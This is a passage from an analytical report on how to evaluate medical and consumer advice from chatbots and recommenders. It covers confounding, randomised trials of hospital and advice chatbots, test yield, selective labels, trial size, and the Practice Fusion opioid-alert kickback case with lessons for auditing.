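People who act on advice often differ from people who don't, as the users of the Medicare tool did. Comparing the two groups, though the obvious approach, is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether the advice did any good.

Suppose a chatbot recommends a set of exercises to 1,000 people with back pain, and the exercises do nothing. Half of these people are determined to get better. They stay active and sleep well, and 70% of them recover within three months. Only 40% of the others do. The determined people are also more likely to follow the chatbot's advice:

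| | Determined | Others | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 400 | 150 | 340 of 550 (62%) |
| Did not follow it | 100 | 350 | 210 of 450 (47%) |

Patients who follow the advice recover 15 percentage points more often, even though the exercises are useless. The bias can also make surgery look harmful when it helps, if the people in the worst pain are the most willing to accept it. A tester can adjust for age, diagnosis and anything else in the records, but records rarely include how determined a patient is.

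The tester also never sees what would have happened to the same person after the other choice. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that past decisions influence the outcomes in the records, and that many predictive methods wrongly treat the two as unrelated. For example, if doctors always send frail patients with pneumonia to hospital, and most recover because of the care they get there, frailty will look harmless in the records. Someone who scored a chatbot against those records might conclude that the chatbot could safely tell frail patients to stay at home.

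Overtreatment makes this worse, because treating healthy people improves the measured results. Suppose a dentist fills 100 decayed teeth, and 90 give no trouble over the next two years. The dentist then also fills 100 healthy teeth, of which 98 give no trouble and two crack because of the drilling. The dentist's success rate has risen from 90% to 94% (188 of 200), although the extra fillings helped nobody. Regret scales won't reveal the problem, since a patient with a healthy filled tooth will probably believe that the filling saved it.

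### Randomising who gets the advice

A tester usually can't randomize who follows advice, but can randomize who receives it. As in the Medicare trial, the tester then compares the holdout group with everyone offered the recommender, including people who ignored it. In the back-pain example, both groups would contain the same share of determined people, so about 55% of each group would recover, and the tester would correctly conclude that the exercises had no effect.

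The outcome data have to come from a source that covers both groups equally, which rules out an app's own logs because the holdout group never opened the app. Researchers also have to measure the outcome late enough to show what the advice led to. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. The experiment compared a simpler chatbot with two designed to help patients prepare for a medical appointment. Users of the specialised chatbots more often said they felt prepared and knew what to ask. They answered immediately after the conversation, so their answers can't show whether the appointment went any better.

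### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

*Directional AI Advice* reports a preregistered trial that did follow patients through to their consultations. It ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Each time a patient booked an outpatient appointment online with a participating doctor, the researchers randomly decided whether to send the patient a link to a chatbot. The chatbot asked about symptoms, discussed possible causes and gave general medical information. Patients had about a day to use it before a consultation that lasted nine minutes on average.

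The researchers also randomised the 179 doctors, so that 117 saw some patients with access to the chatbot and some without, while the other 62 saw only patients without it. This let them check for spillovers, because a doctor who has just had several patients question their antibiotics might start prescribing fewer to everyone, which would make the chatbot's effect look smaller than it was. They found no sign of this, as patients without access received similar care from both groups of doctors.

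The main comparison covered 11,666 completed visits to the 117 doctors. Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had access, or 17.1%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the chatbot's replies to patients, and found that the chatbot gave cautions about drugs far more often than about tests. When it mentioned ordinary drugs, it added a caution 69.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for antibiotics and 90.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time. The chatbot usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.2% of its replies.

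What happened at the appointments matched the advice:

| | Effect of offering the chatbot (points) | Estimated effect of using it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

About 87% of visits led to a prescription and 23% to a test, so offering the chatbot changed a noticeable share of decisions even though most patients ignored the offer. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed health knowledge patients found elsewhere, and prescribing fell more among doctors who had prescribed heavily before the trial. Both patterns are what one would expect if patients raised the chatbot's advice during the visit. In a survey afterwards, 80.6% of the chatbot's users said they had told the doctor about it.

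The researchers attribute this tilt, which was not commercial, to developers' fear of liability, since a developer could be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, whereas patients and the health system pay for a needless test. They sent the patients' opening messages to six well-known models, and all showed the same asymmetry. The models recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, but drugs in only 10% to 56%.

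The researchers argue that the models wouldn't differ so much on drugs if they simply reflected the medical evidence. This is plausible, but some of the variation comes from the scoring, which counted phrases such as "the doctor may prescribe" as recommending a drug without caution. The trial did not vary the chatbot's caution, so it can't confirm the motive. Warning people about drugs while encouraging them to ask about tests may also be reasonable advice for someone who will see a doctor tomorrow.

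### From the offer to the user

The right-hand column of the table gives the effect of the offer divided by take-up, the same calculation used for the $116 saving in the Medicare trial. For prescriptions, that is −4.6 / 0.171, or about −27 points. For tests, it is 2.7 / 0.171, or about 16 points.

The assumption that the offer made no difference to non-users is less certain here than in the Medicare trial, because the hospital also sent patients with access a message encouraging them to use the chatbot. After reading it, some may have prepared questions themselves or asked a different chatbot instead. If this lowered prescribing by one point among the 83% who never used the hospital's chatbot, it would explain 0.83 of the 4.6 points. The estimate for users would then be 3.77 / 0.171, or 22 points. The assumption matters less when take-up is higher. With take-up of 81%, as in the Medicare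 trial, the same one-point change among non-users would alter the estimate by only about a quarter of a point.

Even if the assumption holds, the 27 points apply only to the kind of patient who chose to use the chatbot. Users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. An older patient who had to use it might ignore its advice or follow it more closely.

### Whether the patients were better off

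The researchers don't claim to know whether the chatbot did more good than harm. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics and traditional medicine, so the fall in both could be an improvement, but some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary. The extra tests may have found illnesses that doctors would otherwise have missed, or may have wasted money. Spending on drugs fell by about 7 yuan a visit and spending on tests rose by about 6, though the rise in test spending could be due to chance. Total spending did not clearly change.

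The fall in return visits is the closest thing to a health outcome, but it is weak evidence. It was only marginally significant, and not significant at all once the researchers allowed for similarities between patients of the same doctor. Patients may also stay away because they have recovered, lost faith in the doctor, or gone to another hospital.

In the patient survey, however, 84.5% of those with access to the chatbot said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without it. Patients with access were also slightly less likely to be very satisfied with the visit. Yet the hospital's records showed no clear difference in whether patients bought the drugs or completed the tests that doctors had ordered. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with access were less likely to answer, so the records deserve more weight. Still, 84% of the chatbot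 users who answered called it very helpful.

The researchers looked at the same patients again from October to December 2025. By then the difference in prescribing had disappeared, but visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to include a test, which was also a marginally significant result. If the effect is real, one conversation may have changed what some patients asked for months later, and a trial that stopped after the first appointment would have missed part of the cost of testing.

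### Advice followed, well-being unchanged

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, measured how people felt after following a chatbot's advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The 2,302 participants, chosen to represent the UK population, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, using one of eight versions of the chatbot, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Participants filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being before and after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

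At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their well-being had improved no more than the control group's. Immediately after the conversation, their well-being was 0.09 points lower than the control group's on the researchers' combined scale, after adjusting for each group's starting level. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

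The trial also contains a real example of the back-pain problem. Among people who had discussed a personal problem, those who said they followed the advice gained 0.11 points more by the follow-up than those who didn't. Among people who had talked about hobbies, the gap between those who followed the chatbot's suggestions and those who didn't was even larger, at 0.17 points. A company with only the first comparison could have announced that its advice makes people happier. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may both follow advice and feel better, or that some participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

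The hobby conversation is a demanding comparison because it was also a friendly chat with an attentive chatbot and also produced advice. The trial shows that discussing a problem was no better for well-being than discussing a hobby, but it doesn't show how either compares with no conversation. By the follow-up, well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level, so a large lasting benefit from either is unlikely.

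The 75.6% figure is less reliable because nobody checked what participants had done, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. For someone who had talked about cooking, following the advice could mean trying a new recipe. The 16-point gap between the groups is better evidence of influence, though it too relies on people's memory and honesty.

General well-being is also a crude measure of whether advice was good. A chatbot that persuades someone to have a suspicious mole examined may save their life without making them any happier three weeks later. And the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies (about 0.09% of the chatbot's messages) before participants saw them, so the trial can't show what following harmful advice would do.

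The institute has since enlarged the trial to 6,474 people and added two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro, according to 山下 (2026), *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*. Between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group, but there was still no lasting gain in well-being over that group.

In the original trial, giving the chatbot access to participants' personal details raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised their well-being at the follow-up slightly, by 0.05 points, but not above the control group's.

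Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested personalisation in a trial at Google DeepMind. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. One version had no information about them, one was given summaries of their earlier conversations, and one was given a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. After the first day, people using either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice than people using the plain one. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know its user can feel intrusive. But on the first day the version with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, and they note that its different instructions may explain the result.

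People became more willing to take the advice as the days went on, whichever version they had. Using a chatbot may have made them more reliant on it, but the rise could also partly come from answering the same questions five times or from the order of the topics. This part of the evidence can't separate these explanations, because everyone used a chatbot and there was no randomised comparison with people who didn't.

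At the end of the trial, the researchers tested over-reliance by giving participants suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. The trial mostly measured attitudes during a single week, so it doesn't show whether the advice helped anyone's relationships.

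### The yield of the extra tests

A decision can take years to affect someone's health or happiness, but a diagnostic test gives a result within days. The *yield* of a test is the share of people tested who turn out to have the disease. If more people accept a recommended test and the yield falls, the additional tests are probably finding disease less often than the earlier ones did.

Suppose the mole app advises 1,000 people to have a mole removed and examined. Of these, 600 agree, and 60 turn out to have melanoma, a yield of 10%. The maker then redesigns the advice to be more persuasive. Of the next 1,000 people, 800 agree and 64 have melanoma, a yield of 8%. The fall looks small, but what matters is the yield among the added acceptances:

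yield of added tests = (64 − 60) / (800 − 600) = 2%

Because of the redesign, 200 more people agreed to have a mole removed, and four more melanomas were found. The rise in the acceptance rate from 60% to 80% would look like a great success in the maker's advertising.

The added tests can still be worthwhile at a lower yield. Removing a mole leaves a small scar, while missing a melanoma can be fatal. A 2% yield justifies the removals if missing a melanoma is more than 49 times as bad as removing a harmless mole (0.98 / 0.02), and many patients would say it is. For an operation with serious risks, 2% would be far too low.

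The calculation also assumes that the two sets of 1,000 people were alike. If the app became popular with teenagers between the two periods, fewer of its users would have melanoma, and the yield would fall even if the redesign had no effect on anyone's judgement. The yield could also fall if a laboratory changed its definition of melanoma. Randomly assigning people to the old or new design during the same months avoids both problems.

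The calculation also doesn't show who the added people were. The redesign may have persuaded 250 new people and put off 50 who would have agreed before. If ten of those 50 had melanoma, the new people had 14 melanomas between them, a yield of 5.6%, and the redesign put off some of the people who most needed the test.

Chance also makes the yield of the added tests very uncertain, even when the average yields look precise. The observed difference was four melanomas, but with groups of this size the true difference could easily be as high as 25. That would give the added tests a yield of nearly 13%, higher than the original 10%.

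A steady yield doesn't prove that the advice is good either. If an app recommends too many tests from the start, its yield can stay the same for years. Some tests find abnormalities that would never have caused harm, and these raise the yield without helping anyone. A negative result can also be useful, for example if it spares a patient an unnecessary drug.

The yield test works poorly for treatments, because the treatment often destroys the evidence. Once a dentist has drilled a tooth, nobody can find out whether the shadow on the X-ray would have grown. The tester instead needs independent experts to judge from pre-treatment records whether the treatment was needed.

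In the Chinese trial, yield, the share of tests that find a problem needing treatment, could help show whether the extra tests were worthwhile. Suppose the yield was 30% in the group without access and 29% in the group with access. Per 100 visits, 23 tests would find 6.9 such problems in the first group, and 25.7 tests would find about 7.5 in the second. The 2.7 added tests would have a yield of about 20%, so a tester would have to judge whether finding one more such problem was worth five more tests.

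### When only some outcomes are known

Yield is known only for people who had the test. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the general problem of *selective labels*, where past decisions determine which outcomes we can see. For example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear for trial only if a judge releases him, and a hospital learns what a biopsy would show only if a doctor orders one.

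This makes it hard to compare a doctor's decisions with a recommender's. Suppose doctors test 300 of 1,000 patients and find disease in 60. A recommender run on the same records recommends testing 250 of those 300, including 55 of the 60 with the disease. It also recommends testing 100 patients whom the doctors did not test, and nobody knows how many of them had the disease.

The tester can still work out that the recommender would have found between 55 cases, if none of the 100 were ill, and 155, if all of them were. That range is too wide to be useful, but the tester can narrow it with the reasonable assumption that the 100 were no more likely to be ill than the patients the doctors did test. In that case, at most 20 of them had the disease, and the recommender would have found between 55 and 75 cases. The doctors found 60, which is still inside the range, so the tester can't tell from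 the records which did better.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits for comparisons in which the human decision-maker knew something that isn't in the records, as when a doctor may have seen that a patient looked grey and short of breath. The paper also sets out two conditions under which the data can give a single answer. Tested and untested patients with the same recorded details must be equally likely to be ill, and doctors must sometimes test every kind of patient. Both conditions are hard to meet in practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the doctor knew. Many give extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones, which is impossible if doctors never test anyone like them.

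De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using agreement among experts to fill some of the gaps. If many dentists have consistently left a certain kind of tooth alone, the tester can assume that such teeth are healthy. This is sensible when the dentists are right, but if they all miss the same kind of decay, the test will penalize a recommender that detects it.

Differences between decision-makers can also help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method called contraction, which researchers first used to compare an algorithm with judges deciding on bail. It works only if people are assigned to strict or lenient decision-makers more or less by chance, as when patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free.

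Suppose two doctors at such a clinic see 1,000 patients each. One tests 400 and finds 60 cases of a disease, and the other tests 200 and finds 40. The tester asks the recommender to pick the 200 most useful of the first doctor's 400 tests. All 400 patients had the test, so the tester knows the result for each one the recommender picks. If those 200 include 52 of the 60 cases, the recommender has found 12 more than the second doctor did with the same number of tests.

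This score reflects the first doctor's decisions as well as the recommender's, because both determined which 52 cases remained. The doctor had already excluded 600 patients, perhaps for reasons that the recommender couldn't have known. The method also gives no information about patients whom the recommender would have tested but neither doctor did.

The most direct solution is to collect some of the missing outcomes. In the earlier example, the tester could offer the test to a random 50 of the 100 disputed patients. If six of them were ill, that would suggest about 12 of the 100 were ill. The recommender would then have found about 67 cases (55 + 12) from 350 tests, compared with the doctors' 60 from 300, or about seven more cases for 50 more tests. An estimate from only 50 patients would be rough, but it would be based on evidence instead of an assumption.

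These methods don't work when a doctor or patient decides with the recommender's help. A tester can use old records to see what the recommender would have advised, but not how people would have responded. To compare human, AI and assisted decisions, the tester has to randomise who sees the advice. If the stakes are low enough, another group can follow the recommender automatically. The tester must then measure the same outcome for everyone, including people who received no test or treatment.

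Missing outcomes are a much smaller problem for investment advice, because a tester can estimate what a portfolio would have returned even if nobody bought it. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most of the language models in one study recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did. Investors could lose up to £42,000 in returns for every £100,000 invested over 20 years, with little reduction in long-term volatility, although human advisers' fees would cancel out much of the difference. Like the hospital chatbot's caution about drugs, this caution can harm users even though nobody is selling anything. To test advice on broader financial decisions, the tester needs to model people's lives as well as the markets. MIT Sloan describes a study that evaluated chatbots' advice using a model of how incomes, jobs,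 investments and taxes usually change over a lifetime, so its results depend on how realistic that model is.

### How many people a trial needs

Outcome trials have to be large, because most advice changes outcomes only a little. Suppose 10% of patients without a chatbot have a complication, and the tester wants to know whether the chatbot raises this to 12%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

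n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.12, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group. Telling 10% from 11% takes almost four times as many, about 14,700 per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

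Low take-up greatly increases the number of people the trial needs. If the chatbot raises complications by two percentage points among its users but only 17% of patients use it, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.34 points. The trial would then need about 124,000 people per group. The tester can avoid most of this increase by randomly assigning people to the real chatbot or a neutral version when they open it. Nearly everyone in the trial is then a user, and about 3,800 per group is enough again. The result covers only people who seek out a chatbot, but those are the people its advice can affect directly.

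Rare harms are still hard to detect. If a dangerous illness goes unnoticed in one patient in 1,000, and a chatbot's false reassurance doubles that to two in 1,000, a trial needs about 23,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A trial the size of the Chinese one, with about 5,800 visits per group, would detect it less than a third of the time.

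## Checking a system in use, and who should do it

Even a trial large enough to detect a rare harm tests only one version of a recommender. Its developer may change the model, the options it offers or the sponsors after launch, so someone has to keep checking it. Practice Fusion, a health-records company, let an opioid maker shape its prompts, and the case shows how long a biased recommender can run when no one independent is checking it.

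### The Practice Fusion alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free and made money partly by charging drug companies to create alerts. The alerts appeared on the screen during appointments and suggested tests, assessments or treatments for the doctor to consider. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, an opioid company paid nearly $1 million for an alert about pain, which its marketing department funded and helped design. Another Department of Justice filing names the company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

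The details come from the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in a deal that deferred its prosecution. The two companies first discussed helping doctors screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped that idea and developed an alert to increase sales. A Practice Fusion salesman estimated that the alert would bring the sponsor 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue. He told colleagues, "Don't include the ROI in the proposal", because they would explain the return on investment in person. Under the contract, the project was to follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of the sponsor's products.

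The alert first prompted the doctor to record a pain score. If a patient had repeated scores of at least four out of ten or a diagnosis of chronic pain, it then suggested a detailed questionnaire. Finally, it prompted the doctor to choose a follow-up plan from nine options. One option was opioid therapy, with extended-release opioids in brackets, as the sponsor's marketers had requested. It appeared as prominently as physical therapy or ordinary painkillers, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. In new guidelines that staff at both companies had read, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) preferred non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and advised doctors who did prescribe opioids to start with immediate-release ones.

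The alert ran from July 2016 to the spring of 2019 and appeared about 230 million times.

Practice Fusion admitted that the payment was a kickback and that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. It did not admit that the alert caused the difference. Under the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the company would have to concede that the alert led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions only if it broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach. The criminal charge, the Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), says the alert "caused" doctors to focus on pain, while the agreed facts say only that it "suggested" they do so.

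The government's claims about 13 other sponsored alerts remain allegations, as does its claim that the company obtained certification by misrepresenting what its software could do. The $145 million settlement covers these allegations and the opioid alert. About $26.4 million is the fine and forfeiture for the opioid alert, and the other $118.6 million settles the civil claims.

### Warning signs in the company's own data

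Practice Fusion had worrying data within five months. In December 2016 it told the sponsor that the alert had reached 97,000 healthcare providers and that prescriptions were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also reported that only 39.2% of patients on extended-release opioids had lower pain scores afterwards, the worst result of any treatment it compared. Somebody should investigate when prescriptions shift toward a drug after its maker pays for an alert, and the alert vendor's own data rank that drug last for relieving pain.

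These numbers don't prove that the alert did harm. Doctors may reserve extended-release opioids for the pain that is hardest to treat, which would make the drugs look ineffective. The alert's second and third steps appeared only for patients with persistent or chronic pain, so the doctors who saw those steps most often probably had more patients who might have received strong opioids anyway. If Practice Fusion had switched the alert off for a random holdout group of 5% of its 97,000 providers, it could have compared the rest with 4,850 similar providers. Without random assignment, the higher prescribing rate only weakly supports the claim that the alert led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions.

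Other checks needed no comparison group. The company could have counted how many patients who had never taken an opioid received an extended-release one soon after the alert, a practice the CDC guidelines advised against. Checking a record of who requested each change to the menu would have been even simpler. In January 2016 the sponsor's director of electronic marketing asked for a tick box for starting extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience prescribing them, approved the revised design.

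A lawyer for the opioid company attended the December meeting and considered pausing the programme. Practice Fusion then sent documents for a legal review that did not explain the programme's commercial purpose, and the alert continued for more than two years. Reviewers can easily miss a problem if the company under review chooses what they see.

### The review that the settlement required

The settlement required two layers of review for any future sponsored alert. Allscripts (2020), Practice Fusion's parent company, published the internal rules with a stock-market filing. Before launch, Practice Fusion had to consult doctors with relevant expertise, check that the alert followed any applicable guidelines, and make sure it was "commercially neutral", meaning the sponsor's commercial interests had not influenced it. The company's compliance officer then had to approve it in writing.

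An outside overseer also had to approve each sponsored alert. The Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) barred anyone who had worked for Practice Fusion or had a relationship with it from the role, and the company had to promise not to hire the overseer for two years afterwards. The overseer had a right to documents and interviews, and had to consult medical experts with no financial ties to the sponsor. The Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020) also required the company to keep every version of the code it used for government testing or certification. Breaking the terms carried penalties of $15,000 a day.

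The arrangement had weaknesses. Practice Fusion paid the overseer's bills and nominated the candidates for the role, although prosecutors made the final selection. The overseer reported to the company and the government under a confidentiality agreement, so doctors and patients would not normally see the findings.

The overseer resigned, and prosecutors alleged that Practice Fusion had not given it enough access to information and witnesses, paid all its expenses, or replaced it. The Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* (2022) reports that the company denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 and accepted an 11-week extension. The department's *Settlement & Release Agreement* (2022) states that the settlement was not an admission of liability.

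An independent pain specialist would probably have stopped the opioid alert before launch, because its menu contradicted the CDC guidelines. Specialist review before launch is less useful for a chatbot, whose answers vary from one conversation to the next, or for an alert that favours one of several equally acceptable drugs. The best way to catch such cases is to measure how prescribing changes after an alert goes live, which the overseer's mandate did not require.

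### What to log

Drug advertising has since reached newer tools. EBSCO, which sells a competing subscription product, complains that advertisements appear while doctors wait for AI-generated answers, and cites a recent article in the medical journal *JAMA* that names OpenEvidence as a free tool with advertising revenue. Advertising is a good reason to keep records that could reveal biased answers, though it doesn't by itself show that the answers are biased.

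The log needs an entry for every case, including those in which the system recommended nothing:

| Record | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Free options, such as waiting, rarely appear | Users mostly come with urgent problems |
| Recommendation | A company's share rises after it becomes a sponsor | A new guideline came out in the same month |
| Provider's revenue from each option | Profitable options win when the evidence is equal | They are also more convenient for users |
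| Time to decide | Hard decisions take no longer than easy ones | Users had made up their minds beforehand |
| Choice | Users accept weakly supported advice as often as well-supported advice | The weakly supported advice is cheap and safe to try |
| Later reversal | Returns and cancellations increase | Prices fell elsewhere, or patients recovered |

Decision time is the easiest of these to misread. A patient may take four seconds to accept a reminder to renew a drug because she has used it for years, and another may accept surgery just as quickly after reading about it for a month. A slow decision may only mean that the user was interrupted, or that the advice gave the user more to think about, as the scores in the Medicare trial may have done. Comparing each user's times on easy and hard decisions is more informative than setting a minimum time, though it still can't show what anyone was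 thinking.

A low rate of reversals can also be misleading, because some choices, such as having a tooth drilled, can't be undone the way a laptop purchase can. The log should record whether each choice could be reversed.

### Splitting the acceptance rate

The most useful routine analysis splits acceptance by the strength of the evidence and by what the provider earns. Suppose a health app makes 4,000 recommendations in a month, 1,000 of each kind:

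| Acceptance rate | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provider earns a lot | 90% | 80% |
| Provider earns little | 88% | 45% |

The overall acceptance rate is 76%, which looks unremarkable. The provider's revenue makes almost no difference to acceptance when the evidence is strong, but when the evidence is weak, users accept the profitable options 35 percentage points more often, which suggests that the app is promoting them more strongly.

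The profitable options might also be closer, such as a scan at a clinic next door, while the others involve a long journey. The auditor can compare options with similar prices and travel times, then run a paired audit that changes only the revenue. The people who rate the evidence must not know what each option earns, or they may unintentionally overrate the evidence for a profitable treatment.

Even split this way, acceptance rates don't measure how often the app recommends each option, so the auditor has to track that too.

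### A standing holdout group

The company can keep a small holdout group permanently, so that it always has a current comparison. Suppose 100,000 people use a shopping assistant each month, and a random 5% see a neutral list instead of a recommendation. If about 20% of people in the holdout buy a sponsor's product, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 0.6 points:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 5,000 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 95,000) = 0.0058

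The company would then have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 1.6 points in one month. It should assign people rather than visits, since someone who saw a recommendation yesterday may still act on it today. For the same reason, members should stay in the group for months before others replace them. When alerts go to doctors, the company should assign doctors rather than patients, because an alert about one patient could change how the doctor treats others.

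A difference between the groups shows that the recommender changes what people choose. Good advice could cause that difference, so the company also has to check whether people shift more toward profitable options than toward less profitable ones with equally good evidence.

Some advice, such as allergy warnings, is too important to withhold from even 5% of patients for a test. The holdout group can instead receive the same warnings without sponsored content, which still reveals the sponsor's influence.

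### Regular reviews and alarms

Logs can't show whether the advice was right, so independent experts should review a fresh sample of cases every few months without seeing the recommendations. Most of the sample should be random, with extra cases from the profitable, weakly supported group, where steering would do the most damage.

The company also has to decide in advance which results will trigger an investigation and who can suspend a recommendation. Otherwise, a manager who sees a bad result can keep putting off a response. But a low threshold causes false alarms. If a company tracks 20 measures a month and investigates any result that would occur less than 5% of the time if nothing had changed, it will have about one false alarm a month. With a threshold of three standard errors, it will have about two every three years.

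Suppose the gap in acceptance between profitable and unprofitable options with weak evidence is normally three points, and the company measures it on 1,000 recommendations of each kind. The standard error is then about 2.2 points, so the alarm would go off at a gap of roughly ten points. The 35-point gap in the example is far above that.

The company should keep comparing results with the original baseline. If the gap grows by a point a month, comparing each month only with the one before may never trigger an alarm, whereas the gap would reach the threshold in about the seventh month if compared with the original three points.

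### How companies can game the measures

When a company rewards its staff for raising a number, they can raise it without helping anyone, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose users of a health app accept 600 of its 1,000 recommendations, an acceptance rate of 60%. If the app adds 1,000 reminders such as "drink enough water" and users accept 95% of them, the rate rises to 77.5%, although nobody has made a better decision about treatment.

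The app could also stop advising people who are likely to refuse. Suppose 200 of the original 1,000 recommendations go to nervous patients, who accept only 40 of them. If the app drops those 200, its acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% (560 of 800), but 40 patients who would have followed the advice no longer get it. This is worse than the reminders about water, because some of the 40 may have had a dangerous mole.

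Designers can also make refusal harder by asking for a written reason, hiding the "no" button behind another screen, or counting people who close the window as having accepted. A clinic may have a good reason to ask why a patient is declining urgent treatment, but if the question appears only for profitable treatments, it is probably a trick.

Several safeguards make gaming harder:

- The company reports acceptance for a fixed set of important recommendations, along with the number it made.
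- Accepting and refusing take the same number of steps.
- The company counts completed purchases, treatments and returns as well as clicks.
- The people who earn bonuses from sales don't choose the measures or rate the evidence.
- An outsider writes some of the test cases and keeps them secret.

None of these checks is foolproof. A company can make a holdout's neutral page so awkward that the recommender looks helpful by comparison, or book a sponsor's payment as "research" so it never appears as revenue from a product. Practice Fusion's contract listed $144,600 of the sponsor's money as payment for a retrospective analysis, and the company had put a study in its proposal partly to make the deal look like a medical project. An auditor therefore needs to see the contracts and sales presentations as well as the logs.

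### Who should do the checking

| Auditor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including the ability to run a holdout | Low, since it earns money from the product |
| Buyer, such as a hospital or insurer | Its own users' records, plus whatever its contract allows | Mixed, since it may gain from more treatment or from less |
| Academics | Test accounts, volunteers and any data the company shares | High, unless the company funds the work or can block publication |
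| Regulators and prosecutors | Documents and testimony they can demand by law | High, but they have limited staff and often arrive late |

Developers have to do much of the measuring, because nobody else can easily randomise what users see or record every option the system considered. But their reports deserve the same caution as the acceptance rates they advertise. Practice Fusion, for example, measured its alert's effect on prescribing with adequate care, then presented the shift toward extended-release opioids to the company that had paid for the alert.

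Buyers are better placed to check a system than they may realise. A hospital has medical records that the developer may never see, and it can refuse to sign a contract that doesn't include access to logs and a holdout group. But a buyer's interests can differ from its patients'. A dental practice that earns more from fillings has little reason to investigate software that helps sell more of them, while an insurer may be too keen to find overtreatment. People who use a free chatbot have no buyer to check it on their behalf.

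Academics can publish unwelcome results, but they usually can't see what a company's users did next. The Practice Fusion case shows that prosecutors can obtain the contracts and emails, but slowly. The company told the government several times that it had found nothing troubling, and it tried to limit which documents it handed over. In November 2018, prosecutors told it in writing that they did not regard it as cooperating. When they were ready to bring charges in the spring of 2019, the alert had been running for nearly three years.

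The developer and an outside auditor should therefore divide the work. The developer can run the holdout and keep logs that it can't alter afterwards, while the auditor chooses the samples, inspects the contracts and publishes the results without needing the developer's permission. Buyers or regulators should appoint the auditor and control its payment, even if the money comes from developers. Practice Fusion's overseer had stronger formal rights than most academics get, but still ended up in a dispute over access and expenses.

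### What the law requires

Practice Fusion admitted breaking the Anti-Kickback Statute, an American law against paying for recommendations of goods or services that federal health programmes may cover. The law bans the payment whether or not the recommendation changes any prescriptions, so enforcing it doesn't require measuring influence. But it doesn't apply to ordinary shopping or to steering without a payment, such as advice skewed by legal caution.

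The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that category. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the exclusion covers only software for healthcare professionals. The software must let them independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

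This exclusion doesn't cover patient-facing software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies apply to device software for patients and caregivers. The CITI Program, a compliance-training organisation, calls this area "generally device territory". But software counts as a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside these rules even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

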